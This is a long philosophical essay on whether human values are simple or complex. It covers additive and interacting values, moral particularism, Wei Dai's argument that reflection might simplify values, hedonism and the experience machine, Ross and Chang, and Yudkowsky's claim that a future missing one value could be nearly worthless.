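James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy, while Jones finds the boy already drowning and watches. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting someone die. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected that this assumes that a factor which matters at all must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*). If factors interact, killing could be worse in most cases and no worse in this one. By the same reasoning, freedom of movement may be worth nothing to a person in a coma and still belong on a list of human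 values.

Interaction seems to make values more complex, since a list of weighted values is no longer enough, but Campbell Brown argues that we can nearly always rewrite an interacting valuation as a sum if we choose the parts carefully. In his scheme, the parts of "virtuous and happy" are the statements that follow from it, such as "virtuous or unhappy". We can reproduce the table above by assigning 8 to "virtuous or unhappy", 4 to "virtuous or happy", −2 to "wicked or happy" and −8 to "wicked or unhappy". A virtuous and happy person makes the first three statements true, and 8 + 4 − 2 = 10. The same method gives the other three entries.

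The rewriting doesn't make the description any shorter, though, because it replaces a table of four numbers with four numbers. Kant's view that people should be as happy as they deserve can be stated in one line, but it isn't a sum of separate values. So whether values are additive is a different question from whether they are complex.

### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks that good moral judgement does not depend on general principles. His main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a fact which counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Nate Jackson describes two of Dancy's examples in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases* (2016). When a father hurts his daughter by taking a pin out of her heel, the pain does not count against doing it. Having borrowed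 a book is normally a reason to return it, but not if the lender stole it.

Neither example is decisive. Dancy agrees that a painless method would have been better, which suggests that the pain did count against removing the pin and that the benefit outweighed it. In the case of the book, the underlying reason may have been that things should go to their rightful owners. The same reason favours returning the book to an honest lender and withholding it from a thief.

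This kind of reply works in many cases. Keeling's *A dilemma for reasons additivity* discusses a runner for whom heat and rain are each a reason to stay at home, though rain is pleasant when it is hot. Suppose that the runner should go out if it is both hot and wet, or neither. Let x₁ be 1 if it is hot and −1 if it isn't, and let x₂ do the same for rain. For w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ to be negative when exactly one of the two is present, we need w₁ − w₂ < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ < 0. Adding these gives 0 < 0, so no such weights exist. But the runner presumably cares about being comfortable, and heat and rain matter only through their effect on comfort. Like Simon's ant, the runner has a simple aim, and the complexity comes from the circumstances, in this case the weather.

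Keeling accepts that defenders of adding can reasonably answer such cases in this way, but raises a different problem. Sometimes either of two reasons is enough to justify an action, and sometimes both are needed. If the reasons are equally strong and only one is present, the total is zero. A rule that permits the action at zero gets the first kind of case right and the second wrong, and a rule that requires more than zero does the reverse. A threshold that varied from case to case would fit both, but we would also need a rule for choosing the threshold in each case.

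### Whether competent judgement follows a rule

Particularists can grant that each of these examples has a tidy explanation and still doubt that one set of principles covers every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* calls Aristotle the "forefather" of this view, because he thought that moral generalisations hold only for the most part. The philosopher John McDowell developed the idea in the 1970s. He argued that what a virtuous person knows about how to live cannot be codified, and that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, cases would arise in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong.

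Part of his argument concerns hard cases, in which a person can explain no further and can only say "You just don't see it". According to the lecture notes *Virtue and reason III* (2019), the argument is that if we made moral judgements by deducing them from principles we had learned, such cases would not really be hard, and we would just not be clever enough to work out the answer. But a case can be extremely hard for people even when rules settle it completely. Grandmasters disagree about many chess positions, although the rules determine the value of each one, and the grandmaster who is right may be unable to explain why.

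McDowell also drew on Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. When a pupil learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nothing in the examples or instructions forces the pupil to write 1,002 after 1,000. We rely on the pupil to find the same continuation natural that we do. If this makes moral judgement uncodifiable, it also makes "add 2" uncodifiable, which is about as short as a rule can be. McDowell may be right about what understanding a rule involves, but this part of his argument gives no reason to think that values are complex in the sense of needing a long description.

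Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith defended the opposite view in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They point out that moral judgements respond to facts in an orderly way. We hear that somebody broke a promise and think it was wrong. We change our minds when we learn that breaking it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Everyone learns the word "right" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new ones. This would be hard to explain if right actions had nothing in common that could be described in non-moral terms. So there must be a pattern, and a finite brain must contain some rule that tracks it.

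Tsu answers in *Shapelessness and predication* that they have no compelling argument against the "shapelessness" of moral terms, as philosophers call the absence of such a pattern. Dancy agrees that people acquire a general competence from particular cases. He also allows principles a role as "reminders" of how important a feature can be, according to Smith's *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (2006). Even if moral terms are shapeless, they may not be special. Väyrynen argues in *Shapelessness in Context* that general factors that aren't specific to evaluation can explain why moral words seem to resist definition in other terms.

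The argument from learning is convincing, but it shows only that the rule is finite, and a finite rule can be enormous. People learn to recognise thousands of faces with finite brains, and nobody expects the rule they use to be short.

### How long the rule would have to be

Both sides accept that preferences vary with circumstances, but they disagree about whether a short rule connects the two. If one does, the variety in preferences only looked like complexity. If the rule needs a separate clause for each kind of situation, the complexity remains, as part of the rule.

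Suppose a moral verdict depends on 20 yes-or-no features of a situation, such as whether someone made a promise or whether anyone got hurt. There are 2²⁰ combinations, or just over a million. If the features simply add up, 20 weights and a threshold determine every verdict. If pairs of features can also interact, the rule needs up to 190 more numbers. If there is no pattern, the rule needs a separate entry for every combination, about 130 kilobytes in total. All of these rules are finite, and in all of them circumstances affect the verdict.

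Nobody could have learned a million entries case by case, because seeing every combination once would take 57 years at fifty cases a day. Jackson, Pettit and Smith are therefore right that competent people must be relying on some pattern. But people could also learn a pattern with several thousand exceptions, so the pattern could be much more complex than 20 weights and still much simpler than a million entries.

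One test is to work out a rule from some situations and see how well it predicts choices in others. If √food + √company were the right rule, an observer could work it out from a few of the 81 starting points and predict the choices made from the rest. The evidence that short rules can do this is best for ordinary preferences. A rule with nine weights fitted people's choices of homes well, and the idea that people favour whatever they think serves their values predicted the direction of every effect that Ponizovskiy and colleagues measured. For moral judgement, no short rule has done as well, and philosophers keep finding cases that require adding another clause to a rule.

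They can often shorten the rule again by describing the cases in better terms. For example, "return what you borrowed, unless the lender stole it" becomes "things should go to their rightful owners". But the new rule is short only for a reader who already knows what ownership is. To apply it, the reader has to know who owns something after its owner dies, goes bankrupt, gives it away while drunk or abandons it, and the legal answers fill many volumes.

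## Whether many values survive reflection

Even if people's present preferences take a long time to describe, people might not keep all of them after thinking them over. In 2011 Wei Dai used this possibility to challenge the complexity thesis. He accepted that evolution gave people many separate drives. But he argued that if a person's actual values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, neither evolutionary psychology nor anything else shows that those values are complex. Most apparent values could be mere behaviour that people would discard after enough reflection.

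A commenter asked Wei Dai whether he would really discard boredom, or sympathy for other people. He thought he might. He sometimes wished he didn't get bored so easily. When he asked himself what was wrong with a future in which everyone happily enjoyed the same thing over and over, he found only a dislike of things that are too easy. That dislike probably came from a wish to seem like someone who enjoys a challenge, and he didn't want to base his values on that. He also no longer saw why he should want to keep sympathy when he thought about it for long enough.

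He added that "keep" and "discard" were perhaps the wrong words. He thought people start with intuitions and have to create preferences from them, so they need a reason to create each value.

This standard is too demanding, since no terminal value could meet it, not even pleasure. Wei Dai has a better case against boredom, because he found a motive behind it that he disowned. He reported no such motive behind sympathy.

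### Whether simplicity needs special evidence

One commenter thought the burden of proof lay with Wei Dai, because very few of the values an agent could have are simple, and human brains are full of accidental detail. All that detail could amount to a simple goal, just as all the air in a room could gather in one corner, but the commenter thought nobody should believe it without strong evidence.

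Wei Dai replied that some of the detail in a brain clearly has nothing to do with values. People with Tourette's syndrome may swear at random, and some people become addicted to gambling more easily than others, but nobody would count either trait among those people's values. Another participant doubted that simplicity was rare, since much of mathematics is simple.

The comparison with air can also support simplicity. A list of every molecule's position would be very long, but two numbers, the temperature and the pressure, cover most of what anyone in the room cares about. Reflection might summarise a person's motives in a similar way. The commenter's argument applies to values picked at random, but people who reflect are deliberately looking for principles that unify their judgements, though they may not find any. A third commenter had never seen a simple system of values that didn't contradict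 what people do and say they prefer. This is some evidence for complexity, though Wei Dai would expect such contradictions, because he thinks reflection changes people's minds.

The commenter who had compared brains to air then asked why the answer mattered, since an AI would have to work from people's complicated and uncertain beliefs about the simple values for as long as nobody knows what those values are. Wei Dai answered that it affects what people should try to build. If endorsed values are complex, people should give up on writing them into a machine by hand, and might prefer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and were more the people they wished to be. If endorsed values are simple, somebody might discover them within a few decades and write them down.

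### Values that defend themselves

Another reply was that some values give people a reason to keep them when they reflect. Suppose a mother considers whether to go on loving her son. She judges the question by what she cares about now, which includes his welfare, and she can see that he would be worse off if she stopped. A desire for varied experiences survives in the same way, because the person who has it dislikes the thought of a monotonous future. The commenter who made this point thought such values were hardly more arbitrary than a precise form of hedonism, so people who reflected would probably keep both or neither.

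One objection is that many beliefs also lead people to keep them, which is no reason to hold those beliefs. A conspiracy theorist, for example, can treat all contrary evidence as part of the plot. But a belief can be false even if its holder would never give it up, because its truth depends on the world. By contrast, if endorsed values are just the ones a person would keep, then a value that reliably survives reflection is endorsed.

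Bad motives can also survive in this way. A man who hates foreigners may notice that he would welcome more of them if he stopped hating them, and so decide not to stop. Whether his hatred lasts depends on what else he cares about, and on which of his concerns guide his thinking. A smoker's craving usually has no such protection, because smokers don't rely on it when they decide whether they would like to be rid of it. Self-defence is therefore some reason to expect more than one value to survive, but it can't show how many will, or whether they will be admirable.

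### How simple utilitarianism is

Utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much happiness as possible, looks like a simple view that reflection might produce. A commenter pointed out that it leaves many questions open, and that changing the answer to one of them can completely change what people should do under it.

- **What counts as pleasure.** A simple program could store a number that represents how pleased it is. Storing a bigger number presumably doesn't make the program's existence ten times more valuable, but a utilitarian has to say what would.
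- **How to count copies.** If two computers run exactly the same happy mind in step with each other, there may be twice as much happiness as on one computer, or the same amount.
- **Whether to add or average.** Creating a moderately happy person raises the total but may lower the average.
- **What to do about infinity.** Suppose the universe contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many equally unhappy ones. If we pair each happy person with an unhappy one, every pair sums to zero. But we can also put everyone into groups of two happy people and one unhappy person, without running out of either, and then every group has a positive sum.

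Wei Dai replied that if these questions make utilitarianism complex, then human values are complex only because all values are. That wouldn't show that human values are more complex than those of a machine that maximises pleasure. The commenter agreed and said he was more confident that all values are complex than that human values are especially complex.

However, an unanswered question needn't make a description long. Specifying one of four answers takes two bits, so a theory with twenty such questions needs only forty extra bits. Choosing the correct answers is much harder. Someone who is 90% sure of each answer, and whose errors are independent, has only a 12% chance of getting all twenty right (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Utilitarianism could therefore have a short description and still be very easy to get wrong. The question of what counts as pleasure is an exception, because it has no list of possible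 answers to choose from, and a full answer might have to describe a good deal of the brain.

The commenter also complained that utilitarians had made little progress on these questions in sixty years. Wei Dai thought this was weak evidence, since philosophers had only recently identified some of the problems, had had little reason to be so precise, and might get help from brain science. He also suggested that people who have no intuition about a question may not care what the answer is. This is plausible for some questions about copies, but less so for the choice between totals and averages, where people may have no opinion until they see what each answer implies and then care a great deal.

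### The case for pleasure alone

Long before Wei Dai, philosophers argued that reflection leads to a single value. John Stuart Mill claimed in 1861 that people desire nothing for its own sake except happiness. He knew that misers love money and good people love virtue, but he said these had become part of those people's happiness. This makes his claim hard to refute, but it stretches happiness to include whatever people have come to love. Mill also thought that some pleasures are better than others, and that people who have experienced both can tell which are better.

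Henry Sidgwick gave a more careful argument in 1874. He asked readers to consider calmly whether knowledge or freedom would be worth having if it never improved anyone's conscious experience, and he thought they would say no. He also observed that people tend to praise such things roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. If he was right, people value knowledge and freedom as rough guides to happiness, and would see this on reflection.

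Many people who try Sidgwick's exercise disagree with him, so modern hedonists also try to explain why rival intuitions are unreliable. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend Sidgwick in a 2014 book, use a debunking argument, which undermines a belief by explaining why people would hold it whether or not it was true. Natural selection would have made parents favour their own children even if other children mattered just as much, so the feeling that one's own children matter more is poor evidence that they do. Impartial concern for everyone would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer think it is more likely to come from reason.

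Evolutionary debunking arguments may also undermine the value of pleasure, since natural selection explains why people like pleasure and hate pain. Hedonists usually answer that we know pain is bad by feeling it, without having to infer it from an evolved intuition. But people who love their children may say they also know directly that this love is good.

The argument also assumes, as Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer all believe, that there is a moral truth that the intuitions could be wrong about. Wei Dai defines a person's values as whatever they would endorse. On that definition, the origin of parental love matters only if learning about it would make parents want to love their children less, and most people who learn about it don't want that.

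### The experience machine

Robert Nozick published the best-known objection to hedonism in 1974. He imagined a machine that can give people any experience they want. While they float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, they believe they are writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, even though the machine offers more pleasure than reality does, and concluded that something matters to us besides how our lives feel from the inside.

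Most people refuse to enter the experience machine. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, found that 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter the machine and 13% said they would.

People who refuse to enter the experience machine often do so for irrelevant reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, about a third of the students who refused in Weijers's study gave a reason that the story rules out, such as the risk that the machine would break down. A 2018 study by Guido Löhr found that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople failed to imagine the case properly. Others refused because they had responsibilities, including one philosopher who wrote of being unable to ignore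 a husband and son.

This last kind of answer is relevant to how many things people value, though it distracts from what Nozick meant to ask, which is what would be best for the person choosing. Someone who gives up a lifetime of bliss for their family cares about more than their own pleasure, though a utilitarian could say that what matters is the family's pleasure.

Refusals may also reflect status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he asked students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a program in an experience machine, and that they could now unplug. When they were told nothing about their real life, 54% chose to return to it. The share was 13% when they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50% when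 they were told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions only the 13% and attributes the fall to status quo bias, but a dislike of prison explains much of it, so the 54% is a fairer comparison. If status quo bias is equally strong in both directions, the share who would choose reality without it is halfway between 84% and 54%, or 69%. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different students and different stories, but it suggests that status quo bias explains only part of the preference for reality.

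De Brigard's results are also awkward for hedonists. Half the students turned down a presumably very pleasant life in Monaco. Some may not have wanted to lose the friends and relatives they knew from the machine. Weijers mentions experiments by Basil Smith which suggest that the loss of relationships makes the status quo effect look larger than it is. Staying for the sake of one's friends need not be a bias, and it isn't the same as wanting pleasure. De Brigard still thinks that psychological biases may explain the refusals. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion to the possible biases and points out that people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

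Weijers tried to remove the biases by asking about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all of his best experiences there. About 55% of students said life in the machine would be best for Boris, compared with 16% who would plug in themselves in Nozick's story. Status quo bias seems to explain only some of this difference, because in an earlier version, 60% chose the machine for a Boris who had already spent half his life in one, and 48% chose it for a Boris who was only offered a place. Most of the difference must therefore come from other features of the new story, such as choosing for somebody else.

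Even the 55% need not be hedonists. Boris would have a far more enjoyable life in the machine, and a person can value reality but still think that enough pleasure outweighs it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) therefore changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people, 73 said he should choose reality.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses this result because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. A better objection is that participants gave up no pleasure by choosing reality. Even someone who is 99% sure that only pleasure matters should then choose reality, in case it matters too. So the experiment shows that people give reality some weight, but not how much.

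Whether people would accept artificial pleasure seems to depend on what they would lose. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29% of people would enter the experience machine, which simulates a pleasant life, while 53% would take a pill that gave them similar pleasure but left them in touch with the world.

Together, these results make it unlikely that most people's apparent values are purely hedonistic. They are weaker evidence about endorsed values, because participants read a short story and answered at once. Philosophers have had longer to think, but many learned from textbooks that the thought experiment refutes hedonism. Refusing to plug in also does little to show that people have as many values as Frankena's eighteen, because someone who valued only two things, pleasure and contact with reality, would refuse too.

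### Ross's duties and Chang's covering values

In 1930, W. D. Ross thought that reflection leaves us with several basic duties, including keeping promises, repaying kindness, making up for harm, helping others and not injuring them. He called these *prima facie* duties, because each one settles what to do unless a weightier one conflicts with it. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else. If only good results mattered, we should break the promise, but Ross thought most people would say we should keep it.

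A utilitarian can reply much as hedonists do about the experience machine. People learn to keep promises because the habit is useful, and the habit still influences their judgement about an invented case where keeping the promise isn't useful. This reply is reasonable, but it explains only why people might be wrong. To show that they are, the utilitarian needs an independent reason to trust the principle about good results more than the judgement about promises.

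Ross offered no formula for weighing duties against one another, and said people have to use judgement. Critics often complain that this leaves the most important step unexplained. The philosopher Ruth Chang tries to explain it with covering values, the idea that Walasek and Brown apply to everyday choices. As Okapal describes her theory, each choice has a single more comprehensive value that contains the conflicting values as parts and determines how much each counts in that situation. Different choices can have different covering values, so Chang is still a pluralist.

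Chang's example is a choice between two candidates for a philosophy post. Eff is technically brilliant, and Gee has an easygoing teaching style that students enjoy. Chang says that even God could not know which quality matters more without knowing the circumstances. She argues that circumstances alone don't settle it either, because people who agree about them can still disagree about the right weights, and she thinks a covering value is also needed to determine those weights. Okapal objects that she assumes what she needs to prove, because her claim about God depends on there being no fact about the weights apart from circumstances, which her opponents deny. He is more sympathetic to Ross's view that a person simply judges the balance.

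Chang also argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and yet they aren't equal. Suppose you can't say whether a career in law or in music would be better for you. If the two were equal, an extra £100 a year would make law the better choice. It probably wouldn't, so they aren't equal. An ordinary utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a single number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

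Covering values don't make human values any simpler. A value that contains research, teaching and the correct balance between them takes at least as long to describe as its parts do.

### Whether conflict forces a choice

Some people think reflection must end in a single value because several values will conflict. A hedonist defended this view in another LessWrong discussion. He agreed that people have many evolved drives, but thought they would endorse only one. When two apparent values conflict, he said, people should decide which matters more, and repeat this until only one is left.

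His critic replied that deciding which matters more in one case doesn't require giving up the other value altogether. A person can care about both with fixed weights:

U = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂.

This gives every option a single number, so it can never rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and it is as consistent as any single value. The critic also pointed out that hedonists face the same kind of conflict, since they sometimes have to choose between the happiness of bald people and that of people with hair. Nobody concludes from this that hedonists should care about only one group.

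The hedonist conceded that trade-offs alone don't force anyone to choose one value. He still thought trade-offs lead to conclusions people find absurd, because protecting one value can mean sacrificing another, and that people respond by reducing their values to one. But a single value also leads to conclusions people find absurd, as the experience machine shows. If absurd conclusions are a reason to revise a set of values, they may be a reason to add a value.

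Another participant asked whether people would murder their own child in exchange for greater pleasure. The hedonist said that parents refuse partly because they can't believe any pleasure would make up for the loss. He also said that what people want can differ from what they would like once they had it, and that parents can enjoy their children only by valuing them enough to refuse such offers. But he used "values" to mean what people like, so he was likely to find only pleasure. Most parents would reject the offer even if it included forgetting the child, and they would approve of their own refusal.

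### Whether reflection favours simple principles

The hedonist's critic had once reflected in the way the hedonist recommended, but gave it up. The critic would take two cases that produced strong reactions, such as diverting a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five, and killing a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. The critic then looked for a principle to explain each reaction. When the principles conflicted, the critic went back and forth between the cases until one reaction weakened, and then kept the principle that explained the other reaction.

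The critic came to think that this favours simple principles just because they are easier to think of. The process behind a reaction may be complicated and hidden from introspection. "Save the most lives" comes to mind at once, but a principle with six conditions that fits both cases may never occur to anyone, so people accept the simple one without comparing the two. The hedonist answered that people would correct such mistakes as they learned more. This is fair if people can learn how their own reactions work, but they would need to learn it before the reactions fade.

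The feeling behind a principle may also come from the images people associate with it. Scott Alexander found endless passive bliss appealing when he pictured Buddhists sitting on lotus flowers, and repellent when he pictured addicts with needles in their arms. Someone who pictures only the Buddhists may conclude that pleasure is all that matters. The hedonist's advice was to consider the principle apart from such images, but it isn't clear what feelings people would then have left to judge it by.

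A more basic question is why anyone should prefer simple principles. Scientists prefer a simple curve through scattered data because it usually predicts new data better. Carlsmith asks why this reason would apply to ethics if there is no moral truth to predict. A person who did whatever seemed right in each case would fit their own intuitions perfectly, without any principles. One reply is that slaveholders could have defended themselves by saying they did what seemed right to them. But this counts against following intuitions only if the slaveholders' intuitions were wrong by some standard, and people who deny moral truth have to explain what that standard is.

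Carlsmith thinks there are good reasons to look for principles, but doubts that a bare liking for consistency is one of them. If consistency is just one value among others, people who hold it should weigh it against the rest, and might sometimes accept a little inconsistency to keep something they love. In practice, philosophers treat it as a requirement. Consistency also doesn't imply simplicity. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. They can become consistent by reversing one of these preferences, while still caring about museums, beaches and food.

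### Whether reflection has one end point

If the result of reflection depends on where people start, or on the order in which they consider things, there may be no single set of values that a person would endorse. The commenter who had asked about boredom realised this during the discussion with Wei Dai. If both could modify their own minds, he would first strengthen his safeguards against simplifying his values, while Wei Dai would first weaken his, and they could end up with very different values. Wei Dai agreed, and added that people could diverge just by thinking, if they began with different intuitions about how to resolve conflicts.

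The order in which values are compared could matter even for one person. Suppose someone cares about art with strength 4, saving lives with strength 5 and avoiding offence with strength 3. Each time two values clash, the stronger gains 2 points and the weaker loses 2.

| | Art | Saving lives | Not giving offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Art clashes with offence, then with lives | 8 | 3 | 1 |
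| Art clashes with lives, then with offence | 0 | 7 | 5 |

The person considers the same two conflicts each time, but ends up devoted to art one time and indifferent to it the other. Real reflection is more flexible, since people can go back to earlier cases. But someone who hears the trolley case first may become more willing to push a man off a bridge to save five people, while someone who hears the organ transplant case first may become less willing to divert the trolley or push the man.

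Carlsmith considers the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value, and asks what makes one way of idealising them the right one. Giving them all the relevant information seems a good start, because it corrects mistakes such as drinking petrol they think is gin. But it doesn't tell them how to settle a conflict between two things they want for their own sake.

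Reflection may also change people's values in ways they would now resist. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this has to decide whether the novel would give them an insight or brainwash them. After reading it, they would call the change an insight, but they would also say so if they had been brainwashed. A version of Carlsmith with full information would need a mind far larger than any human one, and might want to fill the world with something the present Carlsmith couldn't understand. He is not sure he should trust that version over his own preference for a world of happy puppies.

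People left to choose their own method of reflection may be undecided about that too, or may choose one that locks in their present errors. Defining the right method as the one they would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Nearly any method can lead people to approve of it afterwards, including one that turns them into devoted makers of paperclips.

Different methods of reflection might still lead to the same values, but philosophers, who reflect on these questions for a living, have not converged so far. In the PhilPeople survey, which let them choose more than one answer, 32% accepted or leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties, 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% towards virtue ethics. They have had only ordinary human lifetimes and brains, so they might agree eventually. Carlsmith also thinks partial agreement may be enough for many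 purposes. For example, hardly any plausible version of him would want to torture cats or spend its life eating bricks.

Carlsmith thinks that when the idealised versions of a person disagree, the person has to choose which to listen to, and that this choice partly creates their values. A friend of his was distressed by the thought that his own ideal self might turn out to be a villain. Carlsmith answered that the friend could simply reject that self.

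If he is right, the complexity thesis may be true of only some people. Someone with a strong feeling that values should be simple might reflect carefully and become a hedonist without making a mistake, while someone who loves variety might keep many values. Wei Dai thought that defenders of complexity might have to retreat to the weaker claim that such hedonists' plans would be bad by other people's values.

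## What is lost when one value is left out

Suppose people would keep several values after full reflection, and a powerful agent acts on all of them but one. *Value is Fragile* argues that the future the agent builds could be worth almost nothing, rather than slightly less than the best one. It describes three minds that each have nearly all of human morality but lack one part.

Yudkowsky imagines three minds that each lack one human value. The first lacks boredom, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it forever. The second seeks the feelings people most enjoy but doesn't care whether anything real lies behind them. It feels that it has made a great discovery, met the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things, as if it lived in Nozick's experience machine. The third doesn't value conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is conscious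 to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't understand consciousness well enough to be sure this last case is possible.

Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, though not that every omission would be. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities whose loss would be worst. Losing liquorice would presumably do no serious harm. But an engineer would need to know whether a given omission was safe, so the risk could be large even if most omissions are harmless.

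Some people find this view provincial, since an alien civilisation might greatly value goals that mean nothing to us. Yudkowsky says he would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't share. But he thinks people who picture such a galaxy already assume that its inhabitants are conscious, enjoy their lives, learn things and don't repeat one experience forever. These are human values too, and most possible goals would produce none of them. This is a good answer to people who picture a lively alien society, but it doesn't address the objection that we shouldn't judge the future by human standards at all.

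The future without boredom is also less clearly worthless than the others. Yudkowsky grants that the repeated moment would be well worth having once, but he thinks the repetitions add nothing. A hedonist would say each repetition is as good as the first, and Wei Dai, who found little wrong with everyone happily enjoying the same thing, might agree. So the example persuades only people who would keep a preference for variety after reflection.

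### Whether boredom would return as a means

A commenter on LessWrong argued that engineers wouldn't need to program boredom into a machine. Any agent that does science or builds spaceships has to explore, and getting stuck on one activity is a common way to fail. A machine that mined gold would get bored of research that produced nothing useful, though never of digging. On this view, boredom is a useful means to almost any goal, so a capable agent would acquire it without valuing it for its own sake.

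Yudkowsky answers that all agents have reason to explore, but not in the way that bored humans do. An agent that wanted only paperclips would first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make them. As research yielded less, it would do less of it and spend more of its time repeating the best method it knew. People keep wanting new things even when searching for them is no longer useful, just as they want sex even when using contraception.

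A simple calculation supports him. Suppose an agent has 1,000 days left. Each day it can repeat the best activity it has found so far, worth b, or try a new one, whose worth is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. On average, trying a new activity yields b − 0.5 less that day than repeating the best one, but raises the worth of each later day by (1 − b)²/2. The agent should therefore stop exploring once b reaches about 0.97, which takes around 33 tries. With a million days left, it should stop after about 1,000 tries and repeat one activity for the remaining 99.9% of the time. An agent with a longer future therefore explores more in total, but spends a smaller share of its time exploring.

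Another commenter pointed out that fruit flies and the coast guard both search in a Lévy flight, a pattern of many short moves and occasional long ones, because it is mathematically efficient. But a coast guard crew stops searching when it finds the boat.

A liking for novelty would also have to be the right kind. People don't mind breathing the same way all day, but they would hate to play one level of a video game forever, even if its colours changed slightly each time. Aliens who counted each shade as new might happily play that level forever. Yudkowsky thinks people want activities that teach them something and are neither as basic as breathing nor as general as thinking. Several readers doubted that this describes everyone. One mentioned people who have played *Mario Kart* thousands of times and still enjoy it, and asked why a machine should make them play something more complicated.

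### Whether competition would preserve what we value

The calculation assumes that the worth of each activity never changes. If rivals kept changing the world, last year's best activity might be a poor one now, and the search for the best one would never end. Another commenter used this to argue that Yudkowsky's conclusion holds only for an AI with no competitors.

The commenter suggested looking at minds that have already evolved. Parrots, dogs and humans get bored, while spiders, sea urchins and most fish apparently don't. The animals that get bored tend to live long, have few young and face varied conditions, so they have to learn during their lives. Minds that competed in a fast-changing world would also have to learn, so they would keep boredom. The commenter concluded that people should study which conditions produce intelligence, curiosity, consciousness and affection, and try to maintain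 them, instead of writing a list of values into a machine.

The pattern has exceptions, such as octopuses, which explore and play even though most live only a year or two and lay thousands of eggs. More importantly, competition preserves a trait only while it helps its owner win. Curiosity probably would help, but it is much less clear that music, mercy or consciousness would. Competition also produced the hatred of outsiders, which some people would like to remove. And competition can end if one competitor defeats the others, which would leave the winner free to spend the rest of time on whatever it liked best.

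### Adding values and multiplying them

How much is lost when one value is left out depends on the form of the utility function. Suppose a good future has ten equally important parts, each scored from 0 to 1. The future's overall score might be the average of these scores or their product.

| | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| One part at 0, the rest at 1 | 90% | 0% |
| One part at 0.5, the rest at 1 | 95% | 50% |
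| All ten parts at 0.9 | 90% | 35% |

If the total value of an outcome is the sum of ten equal parts, leaving one out loses a tenth of the total. The loss may be smaller, because the agent can devote the resources that part would have used to the other nine. For example, if each part is worth the square root of the resources devoted to it, sharing everything among nine parts instead of ten gives √(9/10), or about 95%, of the best total. If the total is the product of the parts, a zero in one part makes the total zero, however well the agent does on the others.

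Neither form seems right for everything. A life without music can still be very good, so music looks like something we add. Consciousness looks more like a multiplier, since joy and friendship seem worth nothing if nobody experiences them. A rule such as

U = consciousness × (friendship + music + knowledge + …)

fits Yudkowsky's claim that some omissions would be fatal and others wouldn't. Someone who thinks that unconscious discoveries have a little worth of their own would add a term outside the brackets, and the loss would no longer be total.

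Even if the total value of an outcome is the sum of separate values, leaving one out is safe only if each has a limited range. Suppose one of them is freedom from pain, and pain can become a hundred times as bad as everything else is good. An agent that ignored pain could then make the total strongly negative.

### Whether near-best futures are a narrow target

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) use multiplication to argue that very few of the futures open to humanity come close to the best. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future, roughly the best one in ten thousand, a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain is as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great".

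Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost entirely as they choose, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Most people would choose the certainty of this future over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. This implies that the utopia is worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future is 1. Moorhouse and MacAskill share this intuition but think it is mistaken.

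Their main reason is that even a rich and contented society could make a serious moral mistake without noticing. It might own digital minds that deserve rights. It might fill the galaxy with machines that feel only bliss when knowledge and friendship matter too, or spend all its resources on knowledge and friendship when only bliss matters. Often no choice is safe, because what one moral view recommends is a disaster according to another.

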